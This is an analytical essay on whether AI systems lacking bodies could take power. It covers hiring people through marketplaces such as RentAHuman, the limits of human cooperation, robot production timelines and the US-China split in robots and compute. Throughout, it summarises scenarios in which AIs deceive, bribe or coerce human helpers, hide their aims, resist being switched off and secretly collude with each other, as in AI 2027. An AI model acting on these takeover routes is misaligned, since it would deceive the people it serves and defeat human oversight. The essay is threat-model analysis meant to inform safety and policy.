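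Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could recruit people to act for them. An AI might offer money or a share of future power, or it might deceive or threaten people. Its human allies could then own property and equipment on its behalf. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet, and thinks we should worry about them even though they have no bodies here.

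In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls AI's lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the idea that AI could take over the world. He replies that AIs could take control of existing machines, such as driverless cars, or speed up the development of robots. They could also manipulate people or pay them, since people already do a great deal of work for clients and bosses they have never met.

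Software can already hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studies RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people to do tasks. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains every physical ability they have, including driving and moving objects.

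Early data show that many people would take such work, but not that AI is using them on a large scale. On one day in February, Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 listed tasks, with median pay of $25. About a third came through channels meant for software, though a person may have been behind some of those. The tasks offered 12,049 places for workers and had drawn about 51,000 applications, but the study's figures imply that only about 295 places, or 2 percent, had been filled. More than nine-tenths of the tasks could be done remotely, so few tested whether an AI can get physical work done in a particular place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns against generalising from this one marketplace until researchers have repeated the study elsewhere.

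An AI could get more physical work done by managing employees than by hiring people for odd jobs, because employees routinely follow a manager's instructions without asking for a separate payment or a full explanation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments test how well AI handles messy work, and running an army would be very different, but they do show that an AI can be placed above people in a chain of command.

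A president or a company's chief executive would have even less need to recruit strangers, because they could use AI for planning and pass the orders down through an existing organisation. The shortage of robots would hardly matter to them at first.

### Could AI make workers ten times as productive?

AI direction might also get much more out of each worker. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced anyone. They multiply three gains:

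2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

and round the result down to 10.

The first two factors come from the same gaps between workers and between firms that Davidson and Hadshar use in their estimate for robots. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. AI could also improve the planning and organisation of whole firms. The third factor assumes that many office workers would move to manual jobs once AI had taken over their old ones.

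The estimate is probably too high. Top firms do well partly because they hire good workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the same advantage twice. Twice as many workers would also have to share the same machines. In a standard production function in which labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by

2^(2/3) ≈ 1.6

instead of 2. If AI achieved half of each of the three gains, output would rise 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5-fold. Davidson and Hadshar say that they are uncertain about the size of the gains, and that AI might take workers beyond the level of today's best, which would push the estimate up again.

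Materials set another limit. Ten times as many cars need roughly ten times as much steel, so a large rise in output requires a similar rise in mining, steelmaking and power generation.

Even a 4.5-fold rise would be very large. The stock of industrial robots would take more than 17 years to grow that much at 9 percent a year. The world's labour force also outnumbers industrial robots by about 700 to one. In the short run, better use of people could therefore add far more physical capacity than new robots could.

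The change would also require a large part of the workforce to cooperate. People would have to accept constant monitoring, and accountants would have to agree to work on building sites. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the speed of the change would depend on regulation and on how well people adapted. A government could attempt this openly over several years, but an AI hiding its aims could not. So the tenfold estimate is more relevant to how strong a country or company could become than to whether an AI could seize power in secret.

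### People can refuse

An AI that relies on people has to keep them cooperating. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a plan, and a general strike can bring down a government even if it controls the police.

According to Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer's team at the research organisation RAND concluded that an AI could drive humanity extinct only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could carry on without human support. An AI that wanted only to rule could keep relying on people, but it would still have to win their help.

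The need for secrecy becomes harder to meet as the number of helpers grows. If each of n helpers independently has a probability p of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each helper independently has a 1 percent chance (p) of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one warning is about 63 percent with 100 helpers and almost 100 percent with 1,000. But people who think they are doing an ordinary job have little reason to raise an alarm, so p could be much lower. If p were one in 10,000, the chance of a warning would be only about 10 percent with 1,000 helpers, though still almost 100 percent with 100,000. In practice, helpers also talk to one another, so their decisions aren't independent. One person's doubts might spread to a hundred others, or a hundred people might each assume that somebody else had checked.

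Many people hired through RentAHuman would not know whether they were working for a person or a program. The platform labelled almost every client as human, including all those that Mehta and Deshkumar traced to software channels. Better checks seem feasible. Seven simple screening rules picked out the suspicious listings with only one false alarm. However, the researchers tested the rules on the same listings they had used to develop them, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that a filter has to consider combinations of tasks that look harmless one at a time.

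A warning also has to reach people who believe it and can act together. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but notes that people can go from peace to fighting very quickly even when there are warning signs, as in civil wars and revolutions. The obvious response would be to switch off the AI's computers, but Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find some way to protect itself from this, perhaps with the help of human allies (*AI could defeat all of us combined*). Those allies would be another group of people who could change their minds. A big data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much power. At about 1.1 kilowatts each, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 110 megawatts, roughly as much as 90,000 American homes.

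Dependence on people is a weaker check once an AI or its backers hold power. Slave owners and colonial governments depended on the people they ruled, often for generations, because those people could not easily organise. In a reply to Vermeer's team, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, so an AI would have as long as it liked to carry out the rest of its plans. On that view, it could take power without robots and build them later. The argument assumes that the AI would keep control, which strikes and mutinies could threaten.

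Robots would weaken the check further. Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI workers could ignore strikes and civil disobedience, and could eventually replace even the supporters who helped in the coup. The ruler could also develop weapons without employing anyone who might expose the project. A would-be ruler may value robots more for their obedience than for any extra output.

### Defeating organised resistance

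How much force an AI needed would depend mostly on how many people fought back. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has fewer than 1,000 soldiers. A few thousand people can therefore be enough to take over a country whose army has hundreds of thousands, because most of the army stays in its barracks.

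A small number of military robots could therefore matter a great deal if they replaced the troops who guard a capital, or if an attacker gained control of machines an army had already deployed. Their importance would depend on their share of the available force, and the world's total stock of robots is a poor guide to that share.

A long war is different because both sides have to replace what they lose. If an army of 100,000 drones lost a tenth of them each week, it would need 10,000 new ones a week, or 520,000 a year, to stay the same size. If a surprise attack didn't win quickly, the outcome would depend on each side's factories, mines and power stations, and the people who worked in them could choose sides.

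Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, so no single one could overpower the rest. He replies that a balance of power would not help if the AIs shared goals and joined forces against people. In that case, only the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans would matter. His reply depends heavily on the AIs cooperating. If half of them kept working for their owners, defenders would have as much AI planning as the attackers, and would also have most of the world's soldiers and equipment.

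A country with fewer machines could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei is unsure how much protection this would give. A powerful AI might find ways to undermine the deterrent, and a government might hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones even if the drones were likely to conquer the country.

### Surviving without people

Self-sufficient AI, in Cotra's sense, would need no human labour. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to maintain the power grid and their data centres. To keep growing, they would eventually have to mine raw materials, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. More efficient software could let them run extra copies for a while without new hardware.

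No major industry is close to this. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100 percent. A modern farm has far more machinery than a medieval one, but the tractors would not plough the fields if all the farmers vanished. Cotra uses three thresholds to describe how this could change:

- **Adequacy:** machines can just about keep producing something without people.
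- **Parity:** removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

The first threshold may be too low for survival, because the machines also have to replace what wears out. If AI chips last five years on average, maintaining the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take 4 million new ones a year, more than a quarter of what the industry sold in 2025. If production without people fell to 1 percent of its 2025 level, it could sustain only about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That might still be enough for a small population of AIs, if the power stations and chip factories could also keep running with production that low.

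AI could have the skills to be self-sufficient before it became self-sufficient in practice. If power companies kept using human repair crews, for example, there might be too few robots to take over when the crews disappeared. Cotra thinks this gap would be short because AI companies and chip makers would want to automate quickly. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

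### Brains or bodies?

Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine *Asterisk* how soon this might happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within 10 years. That forecast assumes large gains in general intelligence while companies automate physical work. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are held back mainly by their brains, as driverless cars were, but Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours, especially their hands. Dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot. Picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force.

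The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes a similar view to Lee's in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Researchers have spent more than 65 years trying to get robots to handle objects, and Brooks does not expect the huge sums investors are spending on training today's humanoids to solve the problem. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised the argument as saying that researchers lack touch sensors that could record the right training data. Collier also gave the usual reply, that other sensors might make up for this, as radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) help driverless cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes.

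The fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* supports Cotra, arguing that an AI able to do essentially all remote work could probably also operate robots, once somebody had built suitable machines. This argument is a better answer to doubts about AI's ability to control robots than to doubts about robot hardware, because it assumes that suitable machines exist.

Even with better AI to control them, there would still be too few robots. Manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and perhaps 25,000 more in the first half of 2026. If all 41,000 were as capable as people and worked around the clock, they could do the work of about 200,000 people. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people.

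### Repair and the slow spread of delivery robots

Cotra asked whether, if robots had bodies as good as ours and production doubled every year, one could rightly extend the trend until there were enough robots. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably once mass production starts, but thought reliability was much harder to forecast. About 10 years ago, Waymo's software already handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent, which means making 100 times fewer mistakes.

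Lee compares the human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype robot that costs $1 million, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. Engineers have built aeroplanes that beat birds in some respects, but they can't build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. They might have similar trouble matching human hands. Cotra replies that AI might skip conventional robots and develop machines inspired by biology, including nanotechnology. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

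Lee's example of slow progress is Starship's sidewalk delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch at about four miles an hour. Lee knows of no major hardware breakthrough that the robot still needed six years ago. Lee is not sure why the robots have spread so slowly, but suspects a mixture of reliability problems, the cost of human maintenance and low profits.

This is good evidence that a working robot can take many years to spread. It is weaker evidence about robots that could build chip factories, because making more AI chips is far more profitable than delivering a sandwich. Growth can also be quick once a company is ready to expand. Waymo's fleet doubled in seven months during 2025, though Waymo also took many years to reach that point.

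### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with good robots, AIs might not know how to do every job. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving all the machines and textbooks behind. Restarting the factories could take the rest of humanity decades, because thousands of specialists knew things about particular machines that aren't in any manual. Economists and philosophers call this tacit knowledge.

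Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could relearn much of what was missing by reading and by trial and error. Lee wonders whether chip factories would gain so much from automation, since machines already do most of the routine work and people largely deal with faults. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. A shortage of trained staff makes it harder to build new factories elsewhere, so AI with their skills would be very valuable.

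Companies have already started to collect practical knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that an AI company is fixing people's pipes, heating and wiring for free, and recording the work with wearable sensors to train robots. Plumbing is a useful test because every old building is different. But plumbers are easy to find and film. Only a handful of people may understand a particular machine in a chip factory, and their employers have good reason to keep this knowledge secret.

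### How many people would an AI still need?

Cotra suggested that an AI civilisation might one day run on millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thought it would need far more people, because physical work is spread across so many places. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and so do thousands of other places where people climb telephone poles or crawl under floors. Robots might do 99 percent of the work at each site and still need a person there for the rest. Lee was unsure whether the number of people needed would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

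The location of work limits how far robots can reduce the number of people AI needs. Suppose AI needs 20 million people today. If robots took over 99.9 percent of the work and the remaining people could be anywhere, 20,000 would be enough. But if the work were spread over 50,000 sites, and each needed five people to cover every shift, AI would still need at least 250,000 people, however little each of them had to do. To get below that number, AIs would need robots that could handle almost any surprise, or a much simpler industry with fewer sites.

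This is why Lee pays special attention to humanoids. Lee expects specialised machines to remain cheaper for most tasks, with people carrying parts to them and fixing them when they break. If robotics advances quickly but factories buy few humanoids, Lee will take that as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra thinks specialised robots could also remove much of the need for people, and would rather measure how many people still work across the whole chain from mines to data centres.

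As the number of people an AI needs falls, the risk of a takeover rises long before that number reaches zero. An AI that needs 20 million people has to keep the support or obedience of a whole society. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra points out, it might get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and everyone else could no longer stop it by refusing to work.

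## What does the gap imply for the timing of an AI advantage?

If the number of robots kept growing by 9 percent a year, a route to power that needs ten times as many robots as exist today would be unavailable for about 27 years. If the number started doubling every year, the wait would be a little over three years. The delay depends mainly on how many machines the route needs and when their growth speeds up.

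### A simple timing model

A route opens once AI is capable enough to follow it and the necessary machines exist. If AI becomes capable after A years and the machines are ready after W years, the route opens after A or W years, whichever is longer. With steady growth, the wait for machines is

W = ln(N / P) / ln(G)

where N is the number the route needs, P is the present number and G is the yearly growth factor, such as 1.09 for 9 percent.

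| Growth in machines | Wait for a doubling | Wait for a tenfold rise | Wait for a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent a year | 8 years | 27 years | 53 years |
| 25 percent a year | 3.1 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| One doubling every six months | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

Growth probably won't be steady. If it changes from G₁ to G₂ after s years, and the route is still closed by then, the wait becomes

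W = s + (ln(N / P) − s × ln G₁) / ln G₂

Suppose a route needs ten times as many machines as there are today, and their number grows by 9 percent a year for five years and then doubles every year. After five years there are 1.54 times as many as now. The number still has to grow 6.5-fold, which takes another 2.7 years, so the total wait is 7.7 years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

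| Assumption changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7 years |
| Growth before the speed-up is 6 percent a year | 7.9 years |
| Growth before the speed-up is 15 percent a year | 7.3 years |
| Later growth is one doubling every two years | 10.4 years |
| The route needs 100 times today's machines | 11.0 years |
| The speed-up comes after ten years | 12.1 years |
| Growth never speeds up | 26.7 years |

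Today's growth rate hardly matters if a speed-up is coming. Raising it from 6 to 15 percent a year shortens the wait by about seven months, while each year of delay in the speed-up adds 10 to 11 months. The growth rate after the speed-up matters more for routes that need more machines. If a route needs 100 times as many machines as exist today, doubling every two years instead of every year adds six years to the wait.

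The number of machines needed is the most uncertain input. It could be 50,000 or 500 million, depending on the route. At one doubling a year, that 10,000-fold range amounts to about 13 years of growth.

When robot growth speeds up probably depends on when AI becomes capable, because AI that can control robots well is the most likely cause of a jump in demand for robots. If such AI arrived three years earlier, the speed-up would probably come about three years earlier too. A change in AI forecasts would then move the expected date of an AI advantage without much changing the delay between capable AI and the machines it needs.

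### Three routes

Suppose a group needs only 50,000 robots to guard key sites. For industrial robots, N / P is then 0.01, so the formula gives a negative wait. The group would still have to gain control of suitable robots, but the slow growth in their number would offer almost no protection.

If a route to an AI advantage needs ten million humanoids, that is about 240 times as many as makers had built by mid-2026. At one doubling a year, reaching that number would take eight years. Production can grow faster from such a low base, though, and the production ceilings that Denain and Rivière estimate imply a wait of three to five years after demand jumps. The wait is three years if output rises from 200,000 to 10 million a year in that time, and five if output reaches only 2 million a year by the third year and keeps growing at the same rate.

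**Full self-sufficiency.** If AI depends on 20 million people, near the low end of Cotra's guess, and each robot can do the work of five, 4 million robots would be enough in principle. Makers could build them in about two and a half to four years after a jump in demand. But the AI would also need other machines, from mining trucks to the equipment in chip factories, so the wait is the longest of the waits for each essential kind:

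W = max(W₁, W₂, W₃, …)

If robots were ready after four years but machines that could maintain a chip factory took seven, the AI would have to wait seven years. A larger AI economy would need far more robots. In Binder's model, there are hundreds of millions of robots about eight years after full automation becomes possible. A plausible range for the wait is therefore three to eight years, or longer if one essential job proves very hard to automate.

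Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of a podcast interview. If the same AI immediately made robots useful for most manual work, adding these waits gives a date between late 2031 and late 2033 for the route that needs 10 million humanoids to open, and between about 2032 and 2037 for full self-sufficiency. Those dates are probably too early, since an AI that can do AI research may still be unable to control a robot's hands reliably.

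### Scenarios that date the build-up

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is the best-known attempt to put dates on a robot build-up. In the scenario, AI that is much better than people at every cognitive task arrives in December 2027. During 2028 the United States and China create special economic zones, where AI plans the work and governments waive most regulations. At first the AI directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, but trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster. More zones open in 2029, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

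A million robots a month is about 20 times the rate at which factories now install industrial robots. It is also slightly more than the 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after a jump in demand. The scenario reaches this rate one year after superintelligence. Its figure and theirs are not strictly comparable, because the scenario has a superintelligence managing zones that make many kinds of robot.

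The events of 2030 require much faster growth. If production doubled every year from the end of 2028, the zones would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, or about 61 million if it doubled every six months. In the scenario, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, which tens of millions of robots could hardly do. The AI Futures Project expects doubling times to shorten, and most of the story's physical growth depends on that acceleration.

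In *AI 2027*, the shortage of robots delays the AI's killing of people but not their loss of control. People probably have their last realistic chance of staying in charge in December 2027, before the special economic zones for robots exist. The AI could attempt a coup then, but people could probably still switch it off, so it gains influence through ordinary politics instead. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) that the AIs are in no hurry and wait until they are almost certain to survive without people.

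The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same team, estimates that AI progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. If everything after mid-2025 happened at 75 percent of that pace, superintelligence would arrive in late 2028, production would reach a million robots a month in early 2030, and the takeover would come in early 2032. But the update measures AI progress, and slower progress in software need not slow factory construction. If superintelligence arrived late but the later steps took as long as in the scenario, robot production would reach that rate in late 2029 and the takeover would come in spring 2031.

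In Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), millions of robots already exist when superhuman AI arrives, so it has almost no wait for them. Dean, who made the compute forecasts for *AI 2027*, wrote the story in three days and warns that it isn't well researched. By early 2032 China has 200 million robots and the United States has 40 million, including construction and household robots. AI doesn't fully automate coding at the leading companies until January 2033.

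China had about 2.3 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, so its stock would have to more than double every year to reach 200 million in time. The IFR expects yearly installations in China to grow by only 5 to 10 percent on average until 2029. Dean's number therefore depends on new kinds of robot, and on a breakthrough in training them that the story places in 2028.

*Android Dreams* describes a slower start. From 2026 to 2030, robot companies automate one narrow task at a time. The leading American company begins with package sorting, using cheap Chinese hardware, and looks for customers once its robots reach 80 percent of human performance. This is closer to how robot companies work today, but less useful for predicting what would happen if one AI could suddenly control many kinds of machine.

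### The lag as warning time

A shortage of machines could give people time to notice what is happening and respond. Making millions of humanoids a year would take many large plants, as well as gear factories, mines and power stations. Satellite images and trade records would show much of this construction before the robots existed, and the workers could report it or refuse to continue.

The amount of warning depends on how quickly the stock of machines doubles. If people noticed the build-up when it reached a tenth of the machines a route needed, the stock would still have to double 3.3 times. That would take 3.3 years if it doubled every year, but only 3.3 months if it doubled every month.

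A few years could make a real difference to safety research. Kokotajlo thinks that ensuring a superintelligence shares human values would probably take more than a year, even with help from AIs, and he isn't certain that a decade would be enough. Even the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* allows only a few months. A lag of three to five years would give researchers much longer, if the AI had not already gained control of the people they needed to warn.

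People may see a build-up and still not stop it. In *AI 2027*, the factories are in full view and people know that the AI could overpower them, but every week without an attack makes them trust it more. The factories also make people richer, and each country has a reason to keep building because its rival is doing the same. Lifland told AXRP that a country that held back would expect another to build and defeat it.

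So the warning would be most useful if governments had agreed beforehand what to do when robot production passed a certain level. It would not help against a route that needed only a few thousand existing machines, because nobody would have to build a factory.

### The lag as a build-up

The same delay could also make the eventual change more abrupt. While robots were scarce, AI could design better ones, write software to control them and plan the factories. Unused computing time is lost, but the designs and software could be kept until production rose. Every new robot could then start work with the best skills available, without the months of training a person might need.

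Abundant thinking makes each extra machine much more useful, as the production function from the earlier worked example shows at an elasticity of 0.5. With one unit each of thinking and machine work, doubling the machine work raises output by 33 percent. With 98 units of thinking and 1.54 of machine work, doubling the machine work raises output by 97 percent, almost in proportion to the added machine work.

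Machines can also accumulate in advance, so the change can begin without anyone having to build more first. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China has nearly a billion robots by late 2035, when it gives a new superintelligence control of them. The numbers of robots and drones and the amount of compute then double every month. People would have far less time to react once the AI took over than the years it took to build the robots.

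Kokotajlo sees a similar danger in pausing AI development while chip factories keep running. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the podcast interview, Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed, the countries might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. The plan therefore lets each country destroy data centres that the other has built since the deal.

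How much thinking builds up depends on what drives AI progress. Davidson and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- **Gradual:** AI can improve quickly only if robots build more chip factories. Thinking and machines then grow together, so little surplus builds up.
- **Bumpy:** better software alone makes AI about 1,000 times more effective, in terms of compute, before progress slows. Industry catches up later. This case produces a large surplus and a long wait for machines.
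- **Rapid:** software improves a million-fold or more and quickly leads to better technology for building chips and factories. The surplus is even larger, but the wait may be short.

Davidson and colleagues note that there has been little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy cases, where industry has to expand before AI becomes far more capable than people.

AI can't prepare everything in advance. A factory design that has only been run in simulation will contain some mistakes that engineers won't find until they install the machines. Preparation should therefore speed up later doublings more than the first.

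Both readings can be true. Suppose capable AI arrives five years before robot production starts to rise, and preparation during those years cuts the doubling time from a year to six months. A tenfold rise then takes 1.7 years instead of 3.3. People gain five years before the rise and lose 1.6 years during it, so they have more time overall. But most of that time passes before any new factory appears, when they may see little reason to act.

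### Who has the robots, and who has the compute?

China has a large lead in robots. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). At the end of 2024 it had about 2 million, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, which had the second most (IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026)). The United States had fewer than Japan's roughly 440,000. The 2025 installations would have brought China's stock to about 2.3 million by the end of that year, around 45 percent of the world's industrial robots.

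China's lead in humanoids is even larger. Chinese companies supplied nearly all the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). But the market is tiny, and a rival that could get the parts could catch up in a few years by building a handful of large factories.

China's lead in industrial robots may also be less useful than it looks. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, points out that most of the robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do one job. They help make cars and electronics, and could help make more robots, but they can't leave the factory to repair a power line. China also still depends partly on foreign companies, which supplied 45 percent of the industrial robots installed there in 2025.

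The United States is far ahead of China in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing single sites may exaggerate the national gap. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives 12 percent as a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, but notes that the true figure is quite uncertain. The American share is about 72 percent.

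If those shares are right, China had about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about one per industrial robot. The United States had more than 30 per industrial robot. China might still have enough compute to operate its robots, because controlling a robot takes much less compute than training a leading model. The American surplus would be most useful for research and planning.

### How much is a head start worth?

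We can express China's lead in robots as time. To make up a 4.5-fold shortage, the United States would have to start a robot boom earlier than China by

ln(4.5) / ln(2) × doubling time ≈ 2.2 doubling times

assuming that both booms grow equally fast once they begin. Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, though the authors of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suspect that the true gap is larger. The table shows what a four-month head start would be worth.

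| Doubling time of machines | Head start needed to make up a 4.5-fold shortage | Growth during a four-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 17 years | 1.03-fold |
| 1 year | 2.2 years | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.1 years | 1.6-fold |
| 1 month | 2.2 months | 16-fold |

The faster machines multiply, the more an early start matters compared with the number of machines a country already has. If machines doubled every year, the United States could have the best AI and still trail China in physical capacity for years. If they doubled every month, a four-month lead in AI would more than make up for China's larger stock. Forethought argues that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give a decisive advantage to a country that leads in both AI and robotics.

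The first doublings would probably take a year or more, so a leader in compute may not be able to turn a short lead into millions of robots. That would take three to five years, and in that time rivals could copy the leader's methods, steal its models or develop their own. The leader would have to keep its lead for much longer than four months, slow its rivals down or choose a route that needed few machines.

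Dean reaches a similar conclusion in *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. When AI improves quickly after automating coding, the United States wins the race because it starts with more compute, but people later lose control of the AI. When AI improves slowly, China has time to use its robots to build chip factories, which turns its lead in robots into a lead in compute. By 2034 it can make an H100-equivalent for $500, compared with $1,000 in the West, where AI companies pay $2,500 because suppliers add large profit margins.

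Davidson and colleagues also expect more countries and companies to share power if rapid progress depends on physical industry as well as software. If software alone drove progress, power would go to whoever already owned the best chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States and perhaps in a single company. If progress also required better chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence. If it also required more factories, mines and power stations, China and the Gulf states could play a large part.

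Even a large industrial lead might not be decisive. In Dean's story, the United States surrenders after China builds an air defence system that can stop nuclear missiles. A reader objected that a country could get around such defences by hiding a nuclear weapon in a shipping container, or could threaten biological attacks. The reader compared this with North Korea in 1994, when the United States was far stronger but did not attack, partly because North Korean artillery could have destroyed Seoul. The leading country has to defend against every such threat, because its rival needs only one that works. That is a good reason to expect a stalemate, unless superintelligent AI could find and disable all the rival's weapons first.

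### Trade, conquest and remote access

As long as trade continued, it could remove much of the split. A million humanoids would cost only about 3 percent of a year's spending on AI. An American company with a useful robot model could buy Chinese bodies for it, if suppliers could make enough of them. The same applies to energy. Another reader of Dean's story calculated that solar panels and batteries to power a $20,000 chip would cost about $4,000, so an American data centre could buy Chinese panels without the US having to match China's power industry.

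Trade also makes each country vulnerable to the other. China could stop exporting robots, magnets and gears just when the United States needed them, and the United States could tighten its limits on chip exports. Stockpiling robots would reduce the danger for a while, but they would still need spare parts.

Conquest is a much less reliable way to get machines. An army that captured a chip factory might find the engineers gone or the equipment sabotaged. Even an undamaged factory would need chemicals and spare parts from abroad. An attacker might therefore do better by denying a factory to its rival than by trying to use it.

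Taiwan is the obvious case. TSMC supplies more than 80 percent of American AI chips in *AI 2027*, where some Chinese officials want to take action against the island. In Dean's story, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan cuts the supply of new AI chips to the United States by 40 percent. If American compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, a cut of that size would reduce the growth to 1.9-fold:

1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.9

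After a year, the United States would be less than four months behind where it would have been. A complete loss of TSMC's chips would do far more damage, especially if it lasted for several years. Even then, the United States would keep its large existing stock of chips.

Remote access may help the country with more robots more than the country with more compute. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in another country and use the results at home within seconds, unless the chips' owner or a government forbids it. An American company can import what a robot in Shenzhen makes, but it can't use that robot remotely to repair a power station in Texas.

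Hacking could change that, because if an American AI could take control of robots in China, it might use them against China or at least stop them from working. A Chinese maker could do the same to robots it had sold abroad if it had kept a way to update their software. Fixed factory arms would be of limited use to an attacker, and workers could cut their power. Driverless vehicles and mobile robots would be more dangerous, especially if they all connected to the same company's servers.

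All this assumes that each country's AI works for that country. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals, and neither shares the goals of the people it is supposed to serve. They secretly agree to cooperate and design a joint successor, which both governments accept as part of a peace deal. The successor then controls both American compute and Chinese factories, so the division between the two countries doesn't slow it down.
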